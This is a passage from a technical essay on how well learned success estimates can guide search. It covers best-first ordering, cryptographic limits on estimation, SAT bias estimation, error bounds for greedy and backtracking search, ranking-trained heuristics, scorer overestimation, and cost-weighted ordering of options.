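For example, G might guess 1011 with probability 0.4, and 0110 and 0100 with probability 0.3 each. Then P(1) is 0.4, while P(0) and P(01) are both 0.6. Best-first search begins with 0 and continues to 01. Extending 01 splits its 0.6 into 0.3 for 011 and 0.3 for 010, so 1 now has the highest score on the list. The search goes back, follows 1 down to 1011, and checks that guess first, even though it lies in the less likely half of the tree. A greedy descent would have ended at 0110 or 0100.

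Best-first search always reaches the guesses in order from most to least probable. Every unchecked guess has some beginning on the list, and that beginning scores at least as much as the guess itself. A guess with probability 0.3 therefore can't come off the list while one with probability 0.4 is still unchecked. Failed checks don't change the order, because ruling out one guess scales up all the remaining scores by the same factor.

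The search also stays small. It extends only strings that begin some guess, and a guess of d digits has d incomplete beginnings, counting the empty string. With M guesses, the search therefore extends at most M × d strings. For 1,000 guesses of 20 digits, this bound is 20,000, compared with more than a million complete strings. The true maximum is 11,023, because there are too few short strings for every guess to have its own.

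G ranks its guesses but gives them no probabilities. Any decreasing weights will reproduce that ranking, but a program can do better by recording how often the first guess is right, how often the second is, and so on. If the third guess is right more often than the second, the search will try it sooner and so improve on G. In case G misses the answer, the program can also spread a little probability over all other strings, which the search will reach after the guesses run out.

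So no information is lost, and for this kind of heuristic the second premise holds. But to compute that P(0) is 0.6, an estimator has to determine which guesses begin with 0, and in general it can do that only by running G or something equivalent. Suppose the input is an encrypted message and G decrypts it with a known key. There is only one guess, and to determine whether it begins with the letter A, the estimator has to decrypt at least the start of the message. Rerunning G for every score would also be very slow. In the example with 1,000 guesses, the search may need about 22,000 scores, two for each string it extends. If G takes one second, scoring takes about six hours, while running G once would produce the whole list in a second, ready to be checked.

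A learned estimator faces another obstacle, because an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each score and can't reproduce an algorithm that needs more steps. Saunders anticipated something like this. He thought the heuristic would cause no trouble if a model that could run G on small problems could also run it on larger ones, but noted that simple deep reinforcement learning was bad at learning such procedures. He mentioned the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a memory it can read and write, as an attempt to do better. Current language models can get past the fixed limit by writing out intermediate steps or running code, but each estimate then takes about as long as running G.

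### Answers that no efficient program can foresee

Without the key, nobody has an efficient G for the encrypted message. Cryptographers idealise this kind of problem as inverting a one-way function f. A program can compute f(x) from x quickly, but no efficient program can recover x from f(x) except in a negligible share of cases. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. Saunders gave the example of finding a string that a cryptographic hash function turns into a given value, but he considered it out of scope because people can't do it either.

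Suppose the one-way function f never gives two inputs the same output, and the task is to find x from f(x) one digit at a time. At each digit, exactly one branch contains the answer, so perfect estimates would lead the search straight to x. If an efficient program could supply those estimates, or approximations good enough to keep the search short, the search could use them to reverse f efficiently, which the definition of a one-way function rules out. The same argument applies to any efficient guidance, including a hand-written heuristic, so one-way functions are no reason to prefer domain-specific rules to a learned estimate.

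Parts of the answer may still be easy to predict. Applebaum and Haitner (2016), in *Foundation of Cryptography*, give the example of a function that scrambles one string and copies a second string to its output unchanged. The function is one-way, but anyone can read half of its input from the output. However, the digits cannot all be highly predictable, as *Hardcore Bits* shows by adding up error rates. If an efficient program could predict each of 100 digits with an error rate below 0.99%, it would get all 100 right more than 1% of the time. So if efficient programs can reverse a function at most 1% of the time, there must be at least one digit that none of them can predict with an error rate below 0.99%. This is a weak guarantee, since a digit that a program predicts correctly 98% of the time would satisfy it.

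Goldreich and Levin prove a much stronger result in *A generic hardcore predicate for any one-way function*. The input is f(x) and a random string r, and the bit to predict is the parity of the digits of x in the places where r has a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, those digits are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1. No efficient program can predict this bit from the input noticeably better than a coin toss.

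That makes it possible to build a search problem in which no efficient estimate can identify the correct first step. The required answer is the parity bit followed by x, so one of the two branches at the root contains the answer and the other is empty. The first bit depends on the parity of digits that the function hides, whereas in Dai's example it depended on the parity of the visible input, which is trivial to compute.

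### The best estimate an efficient program can give

If a perfect estimate is out of reach, the natural substitute is the best one that can be computed with the resources available. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) defines this idea precisely. It begins with a bet about whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. The number settles the question, so in one sense the probability can only be 0 or 1. But someone doing mental arithmetic can still reason that about 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and that the probability is higher for a number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Kosoy and Appel arrive at about 22% (closer to 24% without their rounding). The uncertainty comes from a lack of computing power, since no information about the number is missing.

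Their definition uses the same squared error that training commonly uses. Suppose problems x come from some distribution, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An efficient program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other efficient program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε

where ε becomes negligible as the problems grow. Kosoy and Appel prove that such estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. In particular they are calibrated, under some technical conditions, over any range of estimates that doesn't come up too rarely.

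For the hidden parity bit, they prove that the optimal estimator is the constant ½. It is perfectly calibrated and no efficient program can beat it, but it doesn't help a search. More training data wouldn't change this, even though a program can create any number of labelled examples by picking x and r first and then computing f(x) and the parity.

If an efficient program can generate random problems together with unbiased estimates of their answers, however, Kosoy and Appel show how to construct an estimator that is optimal in a somewhat weaker sense. The estimator runs every program up to a certain length on a sample of these problems, picks the one with the smallest squared error, and uses it on the new problem. This is a theoretical counterpart to the third premise, that a model can learn the estimate from examples. The estimator is far too slow to use in practice, because each extra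 bit of program length doubles the number of programs to test. For some problems that lack such samples, Kosoy and Appel prove that no optimal estimator exists unless the estimating program receives extra advice for each problem size.

A search concentrates on states that score well, so it doesn't visit states in the proportions found in the training data. Kosoy and Appel also show that, given enough advice, an optimal estimator stays optimal when an efficient procedure reweights the problems in this way, but the guarantee weakens as the procedure becomes more selective. If it keeps only 1% of the original distribution, the permitted error ε is a hundred times larger.

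### When the chance is harder to compute than the solution

For SAT, a perfect estimate is about as hard to compute as a solution. For other problems, the estimate can be harder to compute, depending on which "chance of success" it measures.

In 2-SAT, every clause contains at most two variables. Efficient algorithms can decide whether a 2-SAT formula has a solution, and fixing a variable leaves another 2-SAT formula, so a program can answer all n + 1 questions without an oracle. An estimate could instead give the chance that a random completion succeeds, which early Monte Carlo tree search approximated with partly random rollouts. Computing this chance exactly requires counting the solutions below each branch. Counting the solutions of 2-SAT formulas is as hard as counting those of general SAT formulas, and nobody knows an efficient method.

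The solution count can also be a poor guide. Take 20 variables in a row, with clauses requiring that whenever one is true, the next is too. A solution is a run of falses followed by a run of trues, and either run may be empty, which gives 21 solutions among 1,048,576 assignments. A random assignment succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts, although setting every variable to true works immediately. The first variable is false in 20 of the solutions and true in one, so a random completion is 20 times as likely to succeed after choosing false. But if a solver chooses true, every other value follows automatically, so that branch is at least as easy to finish.

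For a perfect estimate on 2-SAT, a program should check whether a solution exists, which is quick and sufficient. For general SAT, neither the existence of a solution nor the number of solutions is easy to compute, and the practical question is how good a rough count can be.

### Estimating the bias of a variable

One way to get a rough count is to treat the clauses as independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) discuss this style of reasoning in general in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A reasoner who knows nothing about how two quantities are related multiplies their averages, then revises the result if she finds a connection. The licence-plate estimate multiplied its factors in much the same way.

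Suppose each clause in a formula contains three variables, and a variable v appears in eight clauses as it is and in four with "not" in front. Setting v to true satisfies the eight and leaves each of the four with two variables, and three quarters of the assignments to those two variables satisfy the clause. Setting v to false satisfies the four and leaves each of the eight with two variables. If the clauses were independent, the ratio of solutions with v true to solutions with v false would be (3/4)⁴ to (3/4)⁸, or about 3.2 to 1, so v would be true in about 76% of the solutions.

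The bias of a variable v is the share of solutions in which v is true. In *Applying Probabilistic Inference to Heuristic Search by Estimating Variable Bias*, Hsu, Muise and colleagues tested whether estimates of bias can guide a SAT solver. Bias is closely tied to the chance that a random assignment to the other variables completes a solution. Both values of v leave the same number of such assignments, so the ratio between the shares of solutions with v true and with v false equals the ratio between the corresponding chances of success.

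The methods they tested refine the calculation above by passing messages between variables. In belief propagation, each variable starts with a provisional bias. For every clause containing v, the program computes σ, the chance that all the other variables in the clause fail to satisfy it, so that the clause depends on v alone. The weight for "true" is the product of (1 − σ) over the clauses that contain "not v", which is the chance that none of them depends on v being false. The weight for "false" is the corresponding product over the clauses that contain v. Dividing each weight by their sum gives v a new bias. If every variable starts at 0.5, σ is 0.25 for each clause, and the first round gives v the same 76% as before. Later rounds use the updated biases in place of 0.5, until they settle or the program gives up.

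Survey propagation adds a third state to represent a variable that no clause constrains. Hsu and colleagues also derived variants of both methods that take smaller steps and always converge. None of these methods involves training, and their estimates come from the formula alone.

To use the estimates, the solver sets the most strongly biased variable to its likelier value, simplifies the formula, and computes new estimates. It sets one variable at a time because separate biases don't show how the variables' values are related. One variable may be true in most solutions and another false in most, while few solutions have both values. A wrong choice loses every solution only if the variable, called a backbone variable in this case, has the same value in all of them.

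Hsu and colleagues first measured accuracy on 500 satisfiable formulas with 100 variables, which were small enough for a counting program to compute the true biases. One of the crudest methods divided the number of clauses containing v unnegated by the number containing v or its negation. It did well on average but predicted backbone variables badly. In formulas where half the variables belonged to the backbone, at least 30% of the backbone variables appeared more often in the form that contradicted their only possible value.

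They then built the methods into MiniSat, an established solver, and ran it on formulas with 250 variables. The best method, a variant of survey propagation, cut MiniSat's average running time by more than half, even counting the time spent on the estimates. In a few trials with 500 variables, it usually found a solution in about a minute, while unmodified MiniSat took about half an hour or failed to finish within two hours. More accurate estimators generally made for faster solvers, but average accuracy was not enough. Belief propagation made the most extreme predictions, and its strongest ones were usually right, but its results varied so much that at every setting they tried, it ran out of time on at least one formula.

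The best variant worked only with a cut-off. The solver followed the estimates as long as at least one variable's two shares differed by 0.6 or more. When none did, it returned to MiniSat's own rules until the next restart. A simplified version of an existing SAT heuristic, which counts how much freedom each choice leaves to the neighbouring variables, came third. It beat several of the probabilistic methods, including standard survey propagation, which was no faster than unmodified MiniSat. On this evidence, a general estimate can outperform rules that specialists wrote for SAT, but the margin depends heavily on how the program computes the estimate, and the winning solver still used those rules for part of the search.

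Any problem in NP translates into SAT, so in principle these estimates could guide a search in almost any domain with a reliable checker. But the experiments used only random formulas that had solutions. Translated problems produce highly structured formulas, for which Hsu and colleagues had only anecdotal reports of success.

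## How errors in the estimate spread through a search

Even the best estimate a program can compute in practice will contain errors. The fourth premise was that search can recover from these errors because the better branch stays on the list. This is true of best-first search, provided enough computation remains to return to that branch. Beam search keeps only a short list and greedy search keeps none, so one wrong comparison in either can permanently lose the solution.

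In best-first search, how much work an error wastes depends on how many levels pass before the estimates become accurate. Suppose the search enters a dead end in a binary tree because the dead end's score is too high. The search extends at most 31 useless states if the scores drop five levels further down, but it may extend more than a million if they take 20 levels to drop.

### The loss from always taking the best-looking step

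Sonoda and colleagues prove a bound for a greedy prover, which always makes the move with the highest estimate and never goes back. Let ε be the largest error in any estimate the prover compares. When the prover prefers a wrong move to the best one, the wrong move's estimate may be too high by ε and the best move's too low by ε. The wrong move is therefore worse by at most 2ε. The prover can make this mistake only while the problem is still unsolved, so the total over all steps is

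loss ≤ 2 × the sum over steps s of P(T ≥ s) × ε_s

The loss is the best possible prover's success rate minus the learned prover's. T is the number of verifier calls until the proof is complete, and ε_s is the largest error at step s. If the error is the same at every step, the bound is twice the error times the average length of an attempt. With an error of 0.02 and an average length of 10, the loss can be up to 0.4, so the learned prover might solve 40% of problems when the best possible prover solves 80%.

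The average length includes failed attempts, each of which uses the whole budget. If the budget is 100 calls and a fifth of the problems have no proof, those problems alone add 20 calls to the average and 0.8 to the bound. For a prover with a large budget and many problems it cannot solve, the theorem may guarantee nothing.

The error has three parts. Approximation error remains when no model of the chosen kind can represent the true values. Coverage error comes from gaps in the training data, and label noise comes from using a limited number of rollouts for each training example. With the best split of labels between new examples and repeated rollouts, halving coverage error and label noise together takes about 2^(d+2) times as many labels, where d is the number of independent ways in which the relevant states differ. That is 32 times as many if d is 3 and 4,096 times if d is 10. The guarantee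 is also very conservative, since with 10,000 training examples and 99% confidence, it requires about 76,000 rollouts per example to bring label noise alone down to 0.02.

The bound improves when the best move is clearly best, because errors can change the choice only where the gap between the two leading moves is at most 2ε. If the share of states where this gap is at most u shrinks in proportion to u, halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter.

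The theorem also assumes that at least one best move is among the candidates. If a proof needs a lemma that the language model never proposes, better estimates won't help the search find that proof. When the best candidate is slightly worse than the best possible move, the bound grows by that difference at each step.

I think the figure of 0.4 is misleading for proofs. The optimal value of a proof state is always 0 or 1, so errors of at most 0.02, or any errors below one half, would never make the prover prefer a dead end to a provable state. Small errors add up in this way only when chance affects the outcome and the true values lie between 0 and 1.

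The theorem is hard to apply to proof search because it requires every estimate to be accurate. A model that is right about 98% of states and completely wrong about the rest has an average error of 0.02 but a largest error of 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

### Sampling steps, and taking them back

Small errors build up when a program samples its steps at random. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that chooses each step with probability proportional to the policy's probability for the step times the estimated value of the result. The value is the chance that the policy's own random completion will pass the checker. If the estimates are exact, every string the program writes passes, and the strings appear in the same proportions as if the policy wrote strings at random and the checker discarded the failures.

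One of their examples uses strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely under the policy, and a checker that accepts any string without a c. Suppose the estimates are correct except that they are 10% too high for strings ending in a. The program should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, the string of all a's becomes about 105 times as likely as it should be, and the string of all b's about 1/130 as likely. Every string the program produces still passes, so the error does no harm if any accepted string will do. It matters if the program needs a varied sample, for instance because only a few accepted strings turn out to be useful.

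In the second example, the estimate reflects each choice one step late. The target favours strings with many 1s, but the estimate for a string ignores its last digit. Both continuations therefore get the same score, and the program chooses digits at random. One step later, the estimate shows whether that choice was good, but a program that only moves forward can't use this information.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk on the tree of partial strings. Each move either adds a letter or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a letter is the policy's probability for it times the estimated value of the longer string. The weight for deleting the last letter is the estimated value of the current string. Half the time the walk stays where it is, which the proof requires for technical reasons. Otherwise it moves with probabilities proportional to the weights.

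An overestimate makes the walk more likely to enter a string but also more likely to back out of it, because the same number is the weight for both moves. In the long run the two effects cancel, and errors at unfinished strings don't change the proportions of the finished strings.

Backtracking makes the search take longer. With exact values, the weights for going forward add up to the weight for going back, so the walk wanders up and down the tree. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the final checker is exact, a run on strings of length H needs about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring slowly growing factors. Some runs stop at an unfinished string and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³, though a small change to the walk brings it back to H². Estimates that are wrong by up to a factor of two make each run up to 16 times as long, but that factor doesn't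 grow with H.

The walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989. They used theirs to turn rough counts of solutions into nearly perfect random samples of solutions for problems such as SAT, so a rough count can be enough for a program that backtracks.

However, being right within a factor is demanding. Taken strictly, it requires every dead end to score exactly zero. If the factor is two, a branch with a one-in-a-million chance must score between 0.5 and 2 in a million, but training on squared error hardly distinguishes one in a million from zero. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee, which requires the errors to be limited only on average over the beginnings of accepted strings. It needs far more steps and ensures only that most accepted strings aren't sampled much too rarely. They show that a limit on the absolute size of the errors, like the ε in the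 greedy bound, is not enough for any efficient sampling algorithm.

In their experiments, a small language model trained on balanced brackets had to complete an unusual opening of a kind it often got wrong. With equal numbers of model calls, no setting of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In a synthetic task where the value was hard to learn at many positions but easy at others, VGB found accepted strings faster than the forward-only program, and its lead grew with length. In most of the other tests, the improvements required extra computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to continuous outputs such as images and robot paths, and reports that backtracking search kept improving with more computation after one-way guidance had levelled off.

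### Nearly perfect heuristics in A*

Researchers asked much earlier how accurate an estimate has to be for A*, which also keeps its alternatives. In 1977, Pohl proved that if the heuristic's error never exceeds a fixed number of steps, the number of states A* extends grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. Gaschnig allowed the error to grow with the logarithm of the distance and still found polynomial growth, and Pearl showed in 1984 that essentially the same bounds hold on average. These results seem to support the fourth premise, but Helmert and Röger point out in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (2008) that the results assume a single goal state and no state that can be reached by two routes. Ordinary planning problems routinely violate the second assumption.

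In Gripper, one of Helmert and Röger's examples, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps and there are 10,092,544 reachable states. If the heuristic is always one step too low, by their formula A* must still extend at least 5,046,269 states. If it is always three steps too low, A* must extend all but 34 of the reachable states, so it has almost no advantage over blind search. Because the robot can carry the balls in any order, about half of all states lie on some shortest plan, and A* has to rule out a slightly shorter plan through each of them.

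*On the Value of Good Advice* (Dinh et al., 2007) proves upper bounds for estimates that are accurate to within a small factor. These bounds depend on how solution costs are distributed, and Gripper has an enormous number of lowest-cost solutions.

This is weaker evidence against success estimates than it looks, because the difficulty lies in proving that a plan is the shortest. Planners that accept any plan solve all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds. Still, a search that doesn't recognise that the balls are interchangeable will waste effort by treating equivalent states as different, however accurate its estimates are. Helmert and Röger recommend removing such symmetries rather than refining the heuristic further.

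### Order matters more than accuracy

A best-first search uses its scores only to choose the next state, so an error matters only if it changes the order of the states. If two branches have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each estimate can be wrong by almost 0.4 without changing the choice. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49, an error of 0.02 can reverse the choice, although that mistake will usually make little difference to the search.

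In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) prove that a search extends only the states on one optimal path if and only if its heuristic is a perfect ranking. A heuristic is a perfect ranking if, for some optimal path, the next state on the path always scores strictly better than everything else on the list. Greedy best-first search ignores the cost so far, so doubling every score or adding ten to it doesn't change the order in which states are extended. A* adds the heuristic to the cost so far, so doubling the heuristic alone can change the order.

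Chrestien and colleagues also compare ways of training a heuristic. The usual method trains a model to predict the true remaining distance from states along known solutions. A model can predict all of these distances perfectly and still give a better score to a dead end beside the path, because the dead end was not in its training data. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example of this failure in a heuristic with zero training error. Chrestien and colleagues' ranking method instead trains the model to rank each state on the path ahead of the other states waiting to be expanded at that point.

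They trained on Sokoban puzzles with three boxes, 15 × 15 mazes and 5 × 5 sliding puzzles, then tested on larger ones. For Elevators, they split a set of existing problems into training and test sets. These are some of the results with A*, as percentages of test problems solved:

| Test | Fitting distances | Ranking states on the path only | Ranking against states off the path |
|---|---|---|---|
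| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| Maze, 60 × 60 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 32 | 36 | 39 |

The ranking method designed for A* beat distance fitting in all eight domains. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, had already found that ranking beat ordinary regression on competition planning problems. But the middle column suggests that ranking explains only part of the improvement. In the maze, most of it came from adding states off the path. A success estimate can also learn from such states if its training data includes failures.

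A ranking also has to suit the search that uses it. A* solved 49% of the largest mazes with a heuristic trained to rank states for A*, but only 37% with one trained for greedy best-first search.

### Why search finds overestimates

A search picks the branches with the highest scores, and a score can be high because the branch is good or because the estimate is wrong, so the search doesn't encounter errors at random. If each step of a ten-step proof instead had an independent 2% chance of a fatal mistake, the proof would still succeed 82% of the time.

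When viable branches are rare, most high scores can be mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 branches are viable, and a detector flags 95% of the viable branches and 1% of the dead ends. On average, it flags 9.5 viable branches and about 100 dead ends, so fewer than 9% of the flagged branches are viable, even though the detector is right about 99% of all branches.

A program that had to pick one flagged branch without checking the result would usually be wrong, but the detector is very useful when a checker tests the result at the end. If the program tries the flagged branches in random order, it needs about 10 or 11 attempts on average to reach a viable one, compared with about 909 without the detector. The checker prevents a wrong answer, but the program still spends time on every dead end it explores, and some dead ends may take hours to fail. If a second detector had the same error rates and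 its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90% of the branches flagged by both would be viable. Running the same model again would probably repeat many of the first run's mistakes.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse scores in the same way. They treat each score as the branch's true value plus a systematic error plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose there is no systematic error, and one viable branch has a true value two standard deviations of the noise above that of every dead end. The chance that a dead end gets the highest score then depends on how many there are:

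| Dead ends competing with one viable branch | Chance that a dead end scores highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

A greedy search faces this risk at every step. If it has a 5% chance of losing the last viable branch at each of 20 steps, it finishes on a viable path only 36% of the time. A beam of width 8 is safer because it fails only when at least eight dead ends outscore every viable branch at once. Joo and Klabjan show that widening the beam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

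They also warn that drawing more candidates at each step produces more dead ends as well as more viable branches. Whether this does harm depends on the scorer's errors. If the viable share stays the same and the noise in the scores is bell-shaped, the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be viable as the number of candidates grows, because very high scores are much more common among viable branches. More candidates make selection worse when the scorer has blind spots, meaning kinds of dead end that it rates above everything else. If one candidate in 1,000 falls into a blind spot, a set of eight has a less than 1% chance of including such a candidate, but a set of 256 has a 23% chance.

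Joo and Klabjan avoid filling the beam with similar branches, because a scorer that overrates one probably overrates the others too. Their method adds up the scores of the branches in a possible beam and subtracts a penalty that grows with their similarity. The penalty is 2 units for two identical branches and 1.41 for two completely dissimilar ones. The method needs no retraining, and it improved scorer-guided search on mathematics problems by 17% to 35% on average.

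Retraining deals with blind spots more directly. A search spends longest on the dead ends that its scorer rates too highly, so these make especially useful negative examples. But a retrained scorer leads the search to new states, where it may have new blind spots, so the program has to keep retraining it. Joo and Klabjan note that retraining takes a lot of resources and that some methods require the correct answers, though an exact checker removes that second difficulty.

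### Guided search against repeated sampling

A naturalways to test a scorer is to compare search guided by it with generating many complete solutions and checking them all. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, made this comparison with two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They used two scorers, one that predicted the chance of reaching the right answer and one that predicted whether each step was correct. Their beam search generated eight candidates per step for every path it kept, while repeated sampling generated each solution straight through.

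They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right, which is the success rate a program would have with a perfect checker at the end. With one finished solution each, guided search was usually well ahead of repeated sampling. On MATH, search guided by predicted success fell behind at four solutions and was about 20 percentage points behind at 32. On GSM8K, search guided by step correctness began more than 20 points ahead, but was behind by the time each method had 16 solutions and trailed by about five points at 32. The comparison favoured the search, which used more computation to produce the same number of finished solutions.

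The reversal was worst on the hardest problems, where guidance should be most valuable. With DeepSeekMath and the scorer that predicted success, the search's lead on the easiest of MATH's five levels fell from 11.6 points with one solution to −3.1 with 32. On the hardest level, it fell from 7.0 to −23.9. When training left out the hardest level, the lead there fell from 1.2 to −32.8. This result counts against a method that trains on small problems to solve larger ones, although Saunders's procedure would retrain after each small increase in size.

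Yu and colleagues traced most failures to selection. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by predicted success, the beam discarded every viable candidate at some step. When they gave the scorer up to 256 candidates for the first step, more problems had a viable candidate in the set, but the scorer's choices improved little and sometimes got worse. That pattern fits blind spots better than bell-shaped noise. Shared beginnings may make this worse, because all 32 paths in a beam can contain the same early mistake, whereas 32 separate samples each start from scratch.

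One remedy is to add some exploration. Yu and colleagues drew candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, instead of always keeping the top scorers. The selection step then kept viable candidates more often, by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by 5 to 12 on MATH levels left out of training. They also tried completing each candidate once and scoring the finished solution instead. This usually helped less, but it worked best when they ignored the original score.

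In a second paper, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, trained a scorer that represents its own uncertainty. It gives each candidate a range of plausible values, wider for candidates unlike those in its training data. To choose a candidate, the program draws one value from each range and takes the highest, then repeats the draw until the beam is full. A candidate with a modest but uncertain score therefore sometimes survives. With Mistral 7B on GSM8K, coverage was as follows:

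| Finished solutions | 1 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary scorer | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

At 16 solutions, the new method removed most of the ordinary search's disadvantage, but it only matched plain sampling and gave up some of the early lead. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports the approach with a theoretical result. In the paper's model, the accumulated loss of a standard search grows in proportion to the length of the search, but it can grow more slowly if the search allows for uncertainty. A cruder safeguard is to use half the attempts for repeated sampling. With 16 attempts, the eight sampled solutions alone would cover 84.7% of the problems, and the search could only add to that.

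Without a checker at the end, the scorer has to choose the final answer as well as guide the search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and its matching scorer on 23 sets of problems. Generating eight independent solutions and taking the one with the best final score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither difference was significant, and both searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so a perfect checker would have raised accuracy by about seven points.

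Greedy best-first search reached only 46.0%, although in theory it never discards a branch. A plausible reason is that it compares partial solutions at very different depths. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the search has to compare more reliable scores with less reliable ones. It also stopped at the first finished solution, so it never expanded any branches still on its list.

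Guidance helped in other experiments. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) allowed each method 64 calls to the same scorer on MATH. Beam search solved 51.8% of the problems, while choosing among 64 complete solutions by their scores solved 42.4%. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model judged an agent's possible next actions on two sets of tasks that involve using software tools. With nine options per step instead of one, the agent's success rate rose by 7.0 points, to 55.7%, on TauBench and by 4.5 points, to 54.3%, on Terminal-Bench.

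These results are compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings. In both favourable experiments, the program had to settle on one answer or course of action, and guided search also beat repeated sampling in their tests when it produced a single solution. Repeated sampling overtook it when a perfect checker could pick out one success among many attempts. For a search with an exact checker, a learned score is therefore most useful when the search can make only a few complete attempts. A search that can make more should leave more room for branches that the score ranks low.

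## Why the likeliest branch is not always the one to try first

The fifth premise was that a search program should always work next on the branch most likely to succeed. This was the best order in the earlier examples with lists of guesses, because every check took the same amount of work. When some checks take more work than others, it can be a bad order even if every probability is exact.

### Probability divided by cost

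Suppose a program has two options and needs only one of them to work. Option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and takes 10 minutes to try. Option B succeeds with probability 0.2 and takes 1 minute. If the program tries A first, it spends 10 minutes and, in the 40% of cases where A fails, 1 more minute on B, for an average of 10.4 minutes. If it tries B first, it spends 1 minute and, in the 80% of cases where B fails, 10 more on A, for an average of 9 minutes. The program should therefore try B first, even though B is less likely to work.

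In general, trying A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B on average, where p is an option's chance of success and c is its cost. Trying B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first exactly when

p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

The same comparison works for a longer list. Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the effort spent on the options before them or the chance of reaching the options after them, so a swap helps whenever the lower ratio comes first. The best order therefore runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. Here the ratios are 0.06 for A and 0.2 for B, so B comes first.

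Ranking options by probability alone can waste a lot of time. If one option has a 51% chance of success and takes 1,000 minutes, and ten others each have a 50% chance and take one minute, a search that starts with the likeliest option takes about 1,001 minutes on average, compared with about 3 minutes if that option is left until last.

Ray Solomonoff, in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), states the rule for a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price, then replaces the price with computing time. The rule requires that the options succeed or fail independently, that the program knows their costs, and that it stops at the first success. (When the program must solve every one of several goals, it should instead start with those most likely to fail per unit of cost.)

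A program can also work on one branch of a search tree for a while and then switch to another. Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane studied this in 1975 using the example of buried treasure, where a digger can choose among several sites but must dig each site slice by slice from the top. In *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991), Geiger and Barnett extend the analysis to trees and give an example with eight slices. One of the top slices takes 10 units of work to remove and has a 10% chance of revealing treasure, the lowest ratio of chance to work among the eight. But 80% of the time, removing it gives access to a slice that takes 1 unit and has an 80% chance. Together the two have a 74% chance and take an average of 10.8 units, and the best plan starts with them.

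The same reasoning can favour leaving a branch half-searched. Suppose branch A has a 30% chance of yielding a solution in its first 10 steps, but the next 1,000 steps add only 10 percentage points. Branch B has a 50% chance, but only after 1,000 steps. B is more likely to yield a solution and takes slightly fewer steps to search fully.

| Plan | Average steps |
|---|---|
| All of B, then A | 1,355 |
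| All of A, then B | 1,310 |
| First 10 steps of A, then B, then the rest of A | 1,060 |

The right score for a branch is its highest ratio at any stopping point, which is 0.03 for A and 0.0005 for B. After the first 10 steps, the program has to score the rest of A again. It could calculate these scores from a success estimate that takes the budget as an input, as suggested earlier for learning from failures. So the fifth premise is wrong as stated, but it needs only a small correction when branches are independent. One number per branch is still enough if that number is the highest ratio rather than the probability of success.

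### Learning the order from examples

In practice a program has to estimate the probabilities. Orponen and Greiner, in *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies* (1990), point out that a small error in them can change the best order drastically. But they prove that it can't change the cost by much. Suppose there are n unknown probabilities and trying everything costs at most C. To find an order whose average cost is within ε of the best, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to try each option

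2 × (nC/ε)² × ln(2n/δ)

times. With ten options that cost 100 in total, coming within 10 of the best with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 trials of each. The formula allows for the worst case, so far fewer may do.

A search program rarely encounters the same branch twice, let alone 120,000 times, so it has to rely on a model that generalises from similar branches. The other half of the proof still applies. If every estimate is within 0.005 of the truth, the resulting order takes at most 10 more units of work than the best one. If the errors can be as large as 0.05, that limit rises to 100, which is the work needed to try everything, so any order would satisfy the guarantee.

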